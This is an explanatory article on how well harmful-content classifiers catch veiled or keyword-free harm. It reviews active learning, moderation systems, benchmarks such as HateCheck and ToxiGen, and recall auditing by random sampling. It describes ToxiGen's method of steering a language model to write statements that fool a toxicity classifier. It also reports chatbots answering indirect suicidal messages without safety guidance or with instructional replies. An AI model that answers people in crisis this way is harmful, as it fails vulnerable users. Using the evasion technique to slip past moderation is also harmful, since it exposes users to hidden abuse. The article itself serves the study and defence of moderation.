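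These are totals for each class, but they imply a minimum recall for the relevant documents that the keywords did not match, as in the experiments of Ein-Dor and colleagues. On task 201 the keywords match 44% of the relevant documents, so a review that reaches 75% recall must have found at least 56% of the unmatched ones. The minimum is 51% for task 207 and 66% for task C. On tasks 203, B and D, the keywords match more than 75% of the class, so a review could reach 75% recall without finding any unmatched documents.

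The TREC tasks are better evidence than the four real matters, because assessors judged a sample that covered the collection. In the real matters, Cormack and Grossman counted a document as relevant only if the original legal team had found it and handed it over to the other side. If that team had missed documents that described the subject in a particular way, the simulation would have treated them as irrelevant too.

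### Whether whole facets go missing

Some lawyers had objected that a seed set chosen by keyword would bias the classifier against certain kinds of relevant document. Cormack and Grossman thought this could easily happen if people trained the classifier only once, but found it hard to imagine the bias persisting under continuous review. Once reviewers have read the relevant documents that are easy to find, the highest-scoring documents left are of a different kind, and the reviewers' labels for these documents change the next classifier.

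They also pointed out that random samples tend to miss rare kinds of document. In their example, a collection contains 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, of which one on average would be relevant, and quite possibly none. The classifier might then learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant, whereas a targeted search could find some relevant ones to train on.

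A year later, Cormack and Grossman (2015) tested the objection directly in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*. They simulated reviews of topics with several facets, measured recall on each facet separately, and found that continuous active learning efficiently reached high recall on every one, including facets that the request only implied. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) presents a version that needs only a short query, a description of the topic or a single relevant document to begin.

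The 2015 study is the strongest evidence that a biased seed set can be harmless. Unlike most experiments that begin from keyword queries, it scored parts of the class separately, and those parts were not overlooked. But researchers can score a facet only if they can identify its members, so the result is better evidence about recognisable subtopics than about wording that nobody thought to look for.

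Legal documents also give a classifier more information than most abusive messages do. In the 2014 study, the classifier used up to 30,000 bytes of each document, including the sender, recipients, subject line and date. An email that mentions an "unfortunate situation" may have the same sender, recipients and technical terms as emails about the "accident". A veiled threat such as "Nice bicycle. It would be a pity if the brakes failed" shares far fewer features with other threats.

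### Reading to the end, or training on a small budget

In a continuous legal document review, people read every document before it counts as found, and each classifier only has to choose the next batch. The review can therefore reach the harder kinds of relevant document later. A moderation classifier has to make decisions by itself once labelling stops, so it must recognise the harder kinds of harm by then.

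Cormack and Grossman's other results give some idea of how much this matters. In these runs, they started from the same keyword seed sets, used least-confidence selection, stopped training after a fixed number of labels, and had the simulated reviewers read the final ranking from the top. The table again shows the number of documents read to reach 75% recall.

| Method | Task 201 | Task A | Median of the eight tasks |
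|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous active learning | 6,000 | 11,000 | 9,500 |
| Least confidence, stopped at 2,000 labels | 237,000 | 210,000 | 57,500 |
| Least confidence, stopped at 5,000 labels | 7,000 | 42,000 | 11,000 |
| Least confidence, stopped at 8,000 labels | 10,000 | 12,000 | 11,500 |

With 2,000 labels on task 201, reviewers had to go through a third of the collection because the classifier ranked many relevant documents very low. With 5,000 labels, the problem almost disappeared. The small budget was probably a large part of the cause, since classifiers trained on 2,000 random documents did even worse on these two tasks. The figures show that a seed set can work well in a long review and still leave a classifier with low recall early on, but they don't show whether the low-ranked documents were mainly the unmatched ones. Silcock and Löwe's hate speech classifiers trained on even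 fewer labels, 1,100, and missed most of the omitted subgroups under nearly every selection rule.

The obvious remedy is to keep labelling, but this soon requires a lot of work. Cormack and Grossman (2016), in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification*, found that the work of continuous review grows in proportion to the number of relevant documents. They concluded that the method suits rare, high-stakes classes, such as legal evidence or security threats, and proposed a version for larger collections. In the eight tasks from 2014, reviewers read roughly 1.5 to 4.6 documents for each relevant one they found. At that rate, finding 7,500 of the 10,000 threats in the million-message example would take about 11,000 to 35,000 labels.

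A messaging service also receives new messages constantly, so its review would never end. It could still treat one day's messages as a closed collection, have people review them until they find almost no more threats, and train a classifier on the result. If that day's threats are typical, the classifier would learn from a much broader set of threats than a keyword search alone would provide.

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) compared two continuous reviews of the same documents in a large Irish lawsuit, one using logistic regression and the other a support vector machine, and found that the choice of tool and method affected recall and cost.

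### OpenAI's moderation system in 2022

Content moderation has no comparable set of studies that count missed documents, but OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one system. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier, built on a GPT language model, for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. OpenAI used it to moderate the text entering and leaving its models. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% (one in 2,500) included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats.

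To find more examples, they scored a large random sample of production text with the latest classifier and chose texts to label through three parallel streams.

- A random stream kept part of the labelled data representative of ordinary traffic.
- A high-scoring stream drew at random from texts above a threshold for each category.
- An uncertain stream used least-confidence selection.

They then combined the streams and used metadata to adjust the mix, weighting each group of texts by the square root of its size. A group 100 times as large as another would get only ten times the weight, which raised the small groups' share of the mix.

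Markov and colleagues tested this procedure against random sampling. Both started with 6,000 labelled public examples, and each of three rounds added labels for about 2,000 of 500,000 production texts. Depending on the category, the three streams yielded 10 to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling. Self-harm examples made up 1.85% of the texts selected by the streams and 0.09% of those selected at random, or roughly 111 and five examples in each set of about 6,000 labels. The classifier also improved more in every category than with random sampling.

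Two of the three streams select by score, so almost all the extra examples came from text that the classifier already recognised to some degree. Only the random stream can reliably pick harmful text that the classifier confidently passes. At a prevalence of 0.04%, 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would include about four about self-harm, of which perhaps one or none would be phrased in an unfamiliar way. The published figures combine all three streams, so they don't show how much each contributed.

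The classifier needed training text from the system's own users (production text) to perform well. The team measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one and close to the proportion of harmful texts for one that guesses. The classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.06 for self-harm on production text. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples, many designed to correct errors on hate speech, raised this only to 0.09. Adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.62.

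Markov and colleagues did not measure recall separately for harm phrased in different ways. This would have been difficult with their test set of about 5,500 production texts, because only around five would have been about self-harm if the set was a random sample. Their regular checks on the labels could not measure it either. For each category, auditors reread ten texts that people had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50%. The second group gave an estimate of how much harm the labellers had missed, but neither group could include a veiled message that both the labellers and the classifier had missed.

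### Synthetic seed texts

The team also avoided keyword search for some of its first examples. They had trouble finding public datasets on self-harm and graphic violence, so they had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write examples. They made the prompts by filling a template with randomly chosen details. In one prompt, they asked for a forum post about self-harm, told by a teenage friend, with some spelling or grammar errors and the word "camera", but without the phrase "self harm" or "self-harm". The team used the generated texts as the first training set and also to train the labellers.

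Banning the phrase is an easy way to weaken the link between a category and its name. A builder could go further and ask for threats that contain no words from a keyword list. Unlike deleting trigger words from real messages, this creates new examples of harm that the keywords don't match. The random details should also make the classifier less likely to associate self-harm with one kind of narrator or setting.

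The prompt banned only the name of the category, though, so the texts could still use other obvious words for self-harm. GPT-3 would also use the wording it was most likely to generate, which may not be how people in distress write. Markov and colleagues noted that it was unclear whether model-written text is diverse enough to match real use. Later, for categories that remained rare after several rounds of active learning, they gave the model existing harmful examples to imitate. People labelled the results, and performance improved noticeably. But the imitations would tend to repeat the kinds of wording in the existing examples.

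Generating more text did not make up for these weaknesses. Performance fell when the team generated twice as many synthetic texts as they had labelled examples and assigned labels from the prompts without having people read the texts. Current language models are much better and could probably write more varied examples, but a builder would still have to test the resulting classifier on real messages.

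### Phrases that the classifier had learned too well

The team looked for over-learned phrases by removing tokens (words or parts of words) from training texts until the predicted probability of harm was about to fall below 0.8, then looking at what was left. On average, texts shrank from 722 characters to 16. Early on, the classifier flagged the phrase "all immigrants" even without anything hateful around it. Of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful.

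Markov and colleagues judged that about 97% of the remaining tokens were unsafe, partly by comparing them with a list of keywords. They took this as a sign that the classifier mostly relied on the right features. The result does suggest that few of the classifier's flags depended on irrelevant words, but a classifier that had learned only a list of trigger words would also do very well on this check. The check uses only texts that the classifier flags, so it can't reveal threats that the classifier misses because they contain no trigger words.

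The remaining 3% included full stops and long passages that the classifier seemed to have memorised. Testers also found that it gave high hate scores to sentences such as "I hate black cats!" and to text containing "#". The "#" errors probably arose because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. The team responded with template sentences in which only the subject changed. A sentence calling a group of people selfish counted as hateful, while the same sentence about a "black blanket" did not. This method works for errors that someone has already noticed, and adding 69,000 such examples raised the score for hate speech on production text from 0.42 to 0.55.

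### Labelling from a written policy

A builder can now do without a seed set by giving a language model a written description of the target class and asking whether each message fits it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, works this way and reasons through the policy before answering. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a smaller model trained for the same purpose, with 9 billion parameters, which reads a policy and a text and returns 1 or 0. The model takes less than 0.2 seconds per text on a data-centre graphics card, so one card could check all of the million messages within 56 hours, and a builder working at that scale doesn't need a keyword filter to save money.

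Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted the model to classify text according to the policy it was given rather than any prior notion of harm, so they trained it on the same texts paired with different policies and different labels. The model could get the labels right only by using the policy. A builder who discovers a new kind of veiled threat can therefore add a sentence to the policy instead of collecting examples and retraining.

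The training labels themselves came mostly from another language model. For each policy, the procedure was as follows.

1. People wrote a draft, and a language model rewrote it in different words with the same meaning.
2. SafetyKit, a labelling tool based on GPT-4, labelled a collection of texts under both versions.
3. People reviewed only the texts on which the two sets of labels disagreed, then revised the policy.
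4. They repeated the process until an F1 score comparing the two sets of labels was above 0.9.

This saves a great deal of labour, but the two versions can agree on a wrong label. If GPT-4 misses the bicycle threat, it will probably label it harmless under both versions of the policy, and "harmless" will become the official label without anyone reviewing the text. Chakrabarti and colleagues built their test sets from the same kind of labels, so a model that makes the same mistake would be scored as correct.

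Their rules for writing policies also favour explicit harm. They wanted different readers to apply each policy in the same way, so they avoided criteria that depend on guessing an author's intentions. This is sensible for training a model to follow instructions, but it tends to leave out threats like the remark about the brakes, which is a threat only because of what the sender means by it.

The results allow a rough comparison with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024 that received the same policies. All rows come from the internal test sets except Ethos, which is an outside hate speech dataset.

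| Type of harm | CoPE: precision | CoPE: recall | GPT-4o: precision | GPT-4o: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89% | 93% | 97% | 78% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 80% | 88% | 91% | 78% |
| Incivility | 93% | 87% | 64% | 89% |
| Sexual content | 96% | 83% | 95% | 72% |
| Self-harm | 83% | 93% | 84% | 93% |
| Harassment | 69% | 78% | 100% | 17% |

GPT-4o found 93% of the texts labelled as self-harm but only 17% of those labelled as harassment. No word list was involved, so the gap must come from how the model interpreted the policy or from errors in the test labels. If GPT-4o had labelled the training data for a smaller harassment classifier, it would have marked about five in six of the harassing texts as harmless. A keyword search would have excluded most unmatched harassment from the training data instead of mislabelling it.

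Language models can therefore remove the need for a keyword seed set, but part of the class may still go missing. Which part now depends on the model's judgement and the wording of the policy. This may well be an improvement, because a model can recognise many phrasings that a builder would not think to list, and newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o. But the *CoPE* results don't separate texts with trigger words from texts without them for any type of harm, and the published tables leave out violent threats. Chakrabarti and colleagues also had not yet checked whether the model treats different groups of people equally well.

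### A few expert labels for unsafe advertisements

In August 2025 Google reported a method that combines a language model's first judgements with active learning to train models to recognise unsafe advertisements using very few expert labels. The blogger joejoe1313 (2025) summarised the steps in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model first labels a large pool of advertisements from a prompt, with few or no examples. The system then groups similar advertisements and looks for overlap between those labelled unsafe and those labelled safe. Experts label only these confusing cases, the model trains on their labels, and the cycle repeats.

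According to PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, the experiments reduced the training data from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500 and improved the model's agreement with experts by up to 65%. That is a reduction of more than 200-fold, so the 10,000x in the title must refer to a more extreme case. If 500 careful labels can replace 100,000 ordinary ones, a builder can put much more care into each label.

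The method needs no keyword search, but it can still miss a cluster. If the first model labels every advertisement for a certain disguised scam as safe, the labels in that group don't conflict, so no expert reviews it. The risk depends heavily on how the system measures similarity, which might place a disguised scam near openly fraudulent advertisements or near honest ones for the same product. A commenter discussing the report on the forum Hacker News asked what the clustering was based on.

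Google tracked progress with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two labellers for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share expected if they labelled independently at their usual rates. Like F1, kappa is more informative than accuracy for a rare class. The same discussion quotes Google's statement that fewer than 1% of the advertisements in its production traffic are clickbait. Suppose that experts find ten unsafe advertisements among 1,000. A model that flags nothing has a kappa of zero. A model that flags five of the ten, with no false alarms, has a kappa of 0.66. It gets the same score whether the five it misses are a random half or all the ones without familiar wording.

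In Google's own account, *Google Ads Safety Report 2025 年版のハイライト*, Sharma writes that the company's latest models detect the intent behind an advertisement better than keyword-based systems did, and that its systems now identify more than 99% of advertisements that break its policies before anyone sees them. Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025. The 99% can only be a share of the violations that Google eventually recognised, since its records would not include violations that it never identified.

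## Tests on harm expressed without trigger words

A tester can find out what a classifier misses by writing harmful messages and checking which ones it catches. If two messages express the same threat, one with a trigger word and one without, any difference in their scores must come from the wording. With enough pairs, the tester can compare recall on the two versions.

A classifier that flags everything would do equally well on both kinds of harmful message, so the tester also adds harmless messages, some of them with trigger words. The table shows how three imaginary classifiers would handle four invented messages if the keyword list contained "hurt".

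| Message | Truth | Keyword matcher | Flags everything | Ideal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will hurt you if you come back." | Threat | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| "Come back and you'll leave in an ambulance." | Threat | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| "My knees hurt when I come back from a run." | Harmless | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| "Call me when you come back." | Harmless | Passes | Flags | Passes |

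### HateCheck

The best-known test of this kind is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which covers hate speech. Its 29 small tests draw on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful messages, and each of these tests covers one way of expressing hate. The other 11 contain harmless messages that differ as little as possible from hateful ones. Most messages come from templates filled with the names of seven groups, so each group appears in the same sentences. The set has 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless messages.

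The tests were run on two BERT classifiers and two commercial services, Perspective (from Google's Jigsaw unit) and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of messages each classified correctly in six of the tests.

| Test | Truth | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dehumanisation | Hateful | 91.4 | 80.7 | 98.6 | 10.0 |
| Implicit derogation | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
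| Hate containing a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja behaved much like a keyword matcher. It caught half of the hate that contained slurs, but at most 10% of any other type of hate written in ordinary spelling. It also wrongly flagged more than 80% of the reclaimed slurs. The other three classifiers had detection rates 14 to 20 percentage points lower for implicit derogation than for explicit dehumanisation. They did even worse on hate that contained slurs, perhaps because they had not learned some of those slurs.

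HateCheck's implicit messages, such as the claim that a named group belongs in a zoo, are also fairly easy. A keyword search for group names would match them but not the threat about the bicycle's brakes.

### Larger collections of implicit hate

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) built a larger collection of real posts, using two lists of swearwords and slurs to exclude tweets rather than to find them. The researchers gathered 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of US hate groups and kept those with words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed any that contained a listed term or that an existing classifier had classified as offensive. Crowdworkers labelled about 19,000 tweets and found 4,909 cases of implicit hate. The best BERT classifier trained on this collection had an F1 of 0.70 for implicit hate, compared with 0.55 for Perspective.

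The BERT classifier missed 36% of the tweets inciting violence and 30% of those complaining that white people are the real victims, but only 5.5% of the threats. The figure for threats is probably too low. The first round of detailed labelling had produced only 57 threats, so ElSherief and colleagues added more from other collections and from tweets that an earlier classifier had flagged as likely threats. They acknowledge that tweets chosen this way may be easier to recognise. They also expanded two other categories, and the three expanded categories had the fewest misses.

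Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write the examples in *ToxiGen*. They prompted it with neutral or subtly hostile sentences about a minority group, and it generated similar ones. The dataset has 274,186 statements about 13 groups. Half were intended to be toxic, and 98% contained no profanity or slur.

For about 14,000 of the statements, they also steered the model towards text that a toxicity classifier would get wrong. At each step, the method chose the next word by a weighted sum,

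λ_L log p_LM + λ_C log p_CLF,

where p_LM is the language model's probability for the word, p_CLF is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class for the text so far, and both weights are 0.5. In a small comparison, 26% of the statements written this way fooled the classifier, compared with 17% of the others.

### Where the gap has closed

In 2024, commercial services still missed most of the implicit hate in ToxiGen. *Lost in Moderation* compared the percentages of hateful texts they missed and harmless texts they flagged in ToxiGen with those in HateXplain, a set of short, mostly explicit posts.

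| Service | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: false alarms | HateXplain: missed | HateXplain: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 | 7 | 20 | 44 |
| Microsoft | 64 | 16 | 10 | 61 |
| OpenAI | 54 | 6 | 9 | 41 |
| Perspective | 75 | 1 | 21 | 42 |

The figure of 54% for OpenAI follows from its accuracy and false-alarm rate. The published 33% is inconsistent with both.

The services seem far worse at implicit hate partly because their thresholds were too high for text without slurs, which caused many of the misses. Perspective's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.83 on ToxiGen and 0.70 on HateXplain. The other three services also ranked hateful texts above harmless ones about equally well on both collections, or slightly better on ToxiGen. A lower threshold would have caught more implicit hate but also raised still more false alarms on posts with offensive words.

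In April and May 2025, Willats, Pennington and colleagues ran HateCheck on current systems for *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025). OpenAI's two hate categories caught all 2,563 hateful messages, including those with implicit derogation, and raised only 23 false alarms. A system from the researchers' own company, Contextual AI, did nearly as well by looking up the relevant parts of a written policy before deciding. Perspective and Meta's open model Llama Guard 3 each caught 81%. HateCheck had been public for more than four years by then, so some of these systems may have been trained on its sentences.

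Willats and colleagues also put three new groups into the templates: homeless people, Trump voters and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). F1 fell from 0.996 to 0.92 for OpenAI's hate categories, and from 0.85 to 0.14 for Perspective's. The wording was otherwise the same, so the change in group names caused the fall. Some of the fall reflects policy, because many definitions of hate speech don't cover these groups.

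Open language models varied more. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Mistral missed 42% of HateCheck's implicit derogation and Flan-T5 missed 29%. Llama-3 missed less than 6%, but it also flagged 94% of the messages that quote hate to condemn it and 71% of the reclaimed slurs. If HateCheck had no harmless messages, Llama-3 would have looked almost as good as OpenAI's service.

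For the best systems, implicit hate is no longer much harder to detect than explicit hate when messages are short, clear-cut and name their target. Some recent papers still say it is much harder. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, cites work from 2021 and 2023 for this claim.

### Indirect expressions of suicidal thinking

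People who are thinking about suicide may write about being a burden or about a future without them, and never mention death. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSuiMind, a collection of such texts. They combined thought patterns that psychologists associate with suicide risk, such as all-or-nothing thinking, with a source of stress, such as a factory closure. A language model turned each combination into a first-person text, and the researchers kept it if two annotators agreed that it expressed suicidal thinking.

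Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, used these texts to compare detection of direct and indirect wording. Their other test set, from Reddit, combined mostly direct statements with an equal number of posts from a general forum for teenagers as harmless examples. They gave language models three kinds of prompt, which asked for balanced judgement, scepticism or great sensitivity. The last column is calculated from the published recall and F1.

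| Classifier | Recall, mostly direct | Recall, indirect | Harmless Reddit posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 85% | 52% | 14% |
| GPT-5, sceptical prompt | 90% | 56% | 15% |
| GPT-5, sensitive prompt | 99.98% | 99% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini, balanced prompt | 90% | 94% | 6% |
| BERT | 97% | 88% | 2% |
| BERT and language models combined | 99% | 99.9% | 4% |

GPT-5's results depended heavily on the prompt. With the balanced prompt it caught only 52% of the indirect texts. With the sensitive prompt it missed just 1%, but it also flagged most ordinary posts. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini did much better with a balanced prompt, so the 52% probably reflects GPT-5's threshold for flagging a text more than its ability to understand one.

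The system in the last row has the most encouraging results. BERT alone classifies short posts when its confidence is high. For all other posts, BERT votes with a language model, which is run on the post with each of the three prompts. All the indirect texts went to this vote, and the system caught nearly all of them, with few false alarms on Reddit.

However, the indirect set contains no harmless texts. A fair test would include equally sad texts by people who are not suicidal, since a classifier that flags any expression of despair would also score close to 100%. BERT may have learned to flag despair in this way, because its harmless training examples were ordinary teenage conversation. The two sets also differ in length and authorship, so wording alone can't account for all of the difference in recall.

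A chatbot also has to respond well to what it detects. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies of eight models to their indirect texts. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama-3.1-70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All eight models are now old, and the study had no directly worded versions of the same texts, so it can't show how much the indirectness affected the replies. *Between Help and Harm* found that models sometimes gave neutral or even instructional answers to indirect requests that they could correctly label as signs of a crisis. A test of detection alone would count those messages as successes.

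More recent models still differ in how they respond to suicidal thoughts. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a language model played a teenage girl who gradually disclosed such thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicide in their first replies. Gemini described the girl's wish to escape through suicide as a desire for peace and suggested distractions, without mentioning safety or where to get help. These are individual conversations, so they don't show how often each model detects suicidal thoughts.

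### Altered spellings and coded terms

People who know that a filter matches certain words can misspell them or agree on substitutes. HateCheck has five tests for misspelling, which change only the characters or spaces in a hateful message. In 2020, Perspective caught between 68% and 89% of these messages, depending on the change, and the two BERT classifiers caught between 38% and 70%. In the 2025 results for open models, Llama-3 caught at least 92% on each test, while Mistral caught between 67% and 78%. OpenAI's hate categories caught all of the messages.

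Coded terms are harder to test because they change. When ElSherief and colleagues read 100 of the implicit tweets that their best classifier had missed, they found coded symbols in 15. They did not report how many tweets with coded symbols the classifier caught, so its recall on coded terms is unknown. The tweets date from 2015 to 2017, and the training data for a model built today probably includes many explanations of the symbols in them.

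A fixed test therefore tends to become easier over time, but new terms are as unfamiliar to a classifier as the old ones once were. To measure this, a tester would need dated messages. Once moderators have worked out what a new term means, the tester can collect earlier messages that used it and check how many the classifier caught before anyone had explained the term. Running the classifier on harmless messages from the same weeks would show whether it had simply become more likely to flag unfamiliar words.

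### Whether training on implicit examples helps

Adding implicit examples to the training data helps, but the gain is usually smaller on text from another source. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing toxicity classifiers on ToxiGen. The table shows AUROC before and after fine-tuning.

| Test data | HateBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, statements checked by people | 0.57 → 0.96 | 0.57 → 0.93 |
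| Latent Hatred | 0.60 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.54 |

Gains were between 0.05 and 0.19 on the last three collections, which consist of human-written text, and nearly 0.4 on ToxiGen. Testing only on ToxiGen would therefore have overstated the gains on human-written text.

Someone building a classifier may have only a few examples of implicit harm. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, used 100 known examples to find others hidden in the training data. They started with social media posts that people had judged offensive but that received low scores from Perspective. They labelled 2,000 of these veiled posts as harmless and mixed them with 8,000 genuinely harmless posts and 2,000 overtly offensive ones. In a test, a BERT classifier trained on this mixture recognised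 97% of overtly offensive posts but only 1.2% of veiled ones.

They then looked for the training posts that had taught the classifier to pass the known cases. Their best measure of a training post's influence on a known case was

Σ ∇L(training post) · ∇L(known case),

summed over the stages of training. Here ∇L is the direction in which the classifier's weights would have to move to increase the error on that post, with both posts labelled harmless. If the two directions are similar, learning from the training post pushes the classifier towards passing the known case.

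In logistic regression with features that are present or absent, the product for two posts labelled harmless works out as

p(training post) × p(known case) × number of shared features.

A training post therefore ranks high if it resembles a known case and already has a somewhat raised score. Han and Tsvetkov also ranked the posts by each property separately. The top 2,000 posts contained 570 veiled offences when ranked by resemblance alone, and 775 when ranked by training error, which they treat as a form of uncertainty sampling. The combined measure yielded 961, compared with 400 expected by chance.

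The next table shows what happened when they corrected the labels and retrained.

| Labels for the 2,000 highest-ranked posts | Veiled offences caught | Harmless posts passed | Overt offences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they were | 1.2% | 99.6% | 97.2% |
| People correct the wrong ones | 37.5% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| All changed to "offensive" | 51.1% | 87.6% | 99.5% |
| Every label in the training set corrected | 76.0% | 94.8% | 98.2% |

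Changing all 2,000 labels caught more veiled offences than any other approach except correcting every label, but 1,039 of the changes were wrong, and false alarms rose from 0.4% to 12.4%. Having people read the posts was slower but much safer. Human review would matter even more in ordinary traffic. A fifth of the posts labelled harmless in this experiment were veiled offences, whereas only 0.6% of unmatched messages in the million-message example are threats, so nearly all the changed labels could be wrong there.

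Han and Tsvetkov chose posts that Perspective had missed, so its starting recall of 1.2% does not measure how well it detected veiled offences in general. Their experiment is better evidence that a classifier can learn to recognise such posts once it has correct labels. It also suggests that user complaints could supply the first few known cases without a keyword search.

### How far to trust the tests

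Written tests contain a much higher share of hate than real traffic does. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. OpenAI's hate categories wrongly flagged 2% of HateCheck's harmless messages. If they wrongly flagged the same share of harmless tweets and still caught all the hate, only about 13% of the flagged tweets would be hateful. HateCheck's harmless messages are deliberately difficult, so precision in practice could be higher. But in Tonneau and colleagues' own test on their tweets, GPT-5.1 also reached high recall only with very low precision. Many of the false alarms from the other classifiers they tested were offensive tweets that didn't attack a protected group.

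Suicide research has a similar difficulty. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most studies give chatbots single messages written by researchers. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* instead used what young people had typed on their phones. Real typing includes sad but harmless texts, which DeepSuiMind lacks. GPT-4o mini did not separate suicidal language well from other signs of distress in brief trials without labelled examples, so the team added eight labelled examples to the prompt.

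Some of the misses counted in these tests involve statements whose labels are disputed. All three annotators agreed on only 46% of the tweets in Latent Hatred and 55% of a sample from ToxiGen. In a smaller check of ToxiGen, annotators looked at statements that GPT-3 had written as toxic. They agreed that 68% of the ordinary statements were toxic, and 40% of those written to fool a classifier. If a tester took the intended labels as the truth, a classifier that always agreed with the annotators would appear to miss 32% of the first kind and 60% of the second.

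Disputed labels can't explain all the misses. *Lost in Moderation* used only ToxiGen statements on which the annotators agreed, and Perspective still missed 75% of the hateful ones. Veiled harm isn't always controversial, either. Of the veiled posts in Han and Tsvetkov's experiment that had more than one annotation, 87% were judged offensive by all their annotators.

Removing disputed cases makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about when it is hateful, and dropped 173 messages from templates that had caused disagreement. A perfect score on HateCheck therefore applies only to hate that almost everyone recognises. A tester can keep the disputed messages and report recall on them separately. If a classifier misses veiled threats that every annotator recognised, the builder needs more examples like them. The builder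 may instead need to define the target class more clearly if the misses are on disputed messages.

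## Checking what is still missed with random samples

Written tests cover only the wording a tester thinks of. To find out how much harm a classifier misses in real traffic, people need to read a random sample of the messages it let through.

Suppose that the final classifier in the million-message example flags 8,000 messages. People read them all and find 4,400 threats. The builder then draws 2,000 of the 992,000 unflagged messages at random, and people find 11 threats among them. Each sampled message stands for 496 unflagged ones, so the classifier has missed about 11 × 496 = 5,456 threats. The estimated recall is

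4,400 / (4,400 + 5,456) = 45%.

The true recall is 44%, but the builder doesn't know that, and an estimate based on 11 messages is rough. The standard 95% interval for a count of 11 runs from about 5.5 to 19.7. Multiplying by 496 gives about 2,720 to 9,760 missed threats, which puts recall between 31% and 62%. This range is wide, but it rules out the 95% recall that the builder would get from a test on matched messages.

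Even if a sample contained no threats, the classifier could still have missed some. The upper limit for a count of zero is 3.7, which corresponds to about 1,830 missed threats, so recall could be as low as 71%.

### What more labels would buy

The table shows the interval for different sample sizes, assuming that each sample contains about the expected number of threats.

| Unflagged messages labelled | Threats found | 95% interval for recall |
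|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 20% to 78% |
| 2,000 | 11 | 31% to 62% |
| 8,000 | 45 | 37% to 52% |
| 20,000 | 113 | 40% to 49% |
| 50,000 | 282 | 41% to 47% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many labels. Dell and Rambachan suggest that a couple of hundred careful labels are often enough to correct a reasonably accurate two-way classifier. But for a class this rare, 200 unflagged messages would contain about one missed threat.

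### Sampling some score ranges more heavily

The builder can often do better with a stratified audit, which divides the unflagged messages into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. Suppose one group contains the 50,000 unflagged messages with the highest scores, and the other contains the remaining 942,000. People label 400 random messages from the first group and 1,600 from the second. Each threat found in the first sample represents 125 messages, and each one found in the second represents 589.

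How much this helps depends on where the missed threats are. The intervals below are approximate.

| Where most missed threats are | Found in the high-scoring sample | Found in the low-scoring sample | Estimated number missed | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40 | 1 | 5,589 | 33% to 52% |
| Far below it | 8 | 8 | 5,710 | 30% to 60% |

In the first case, the interval is 19 points wide, compared with 31 for a simple random sample of the same size. In the second case, there is almost no gain, because most of the missed threats are in the less heavily sampled group. Veiled threats that the classifier confidently passes would be in that group, so a builder worried about them should keep most of the labels there.

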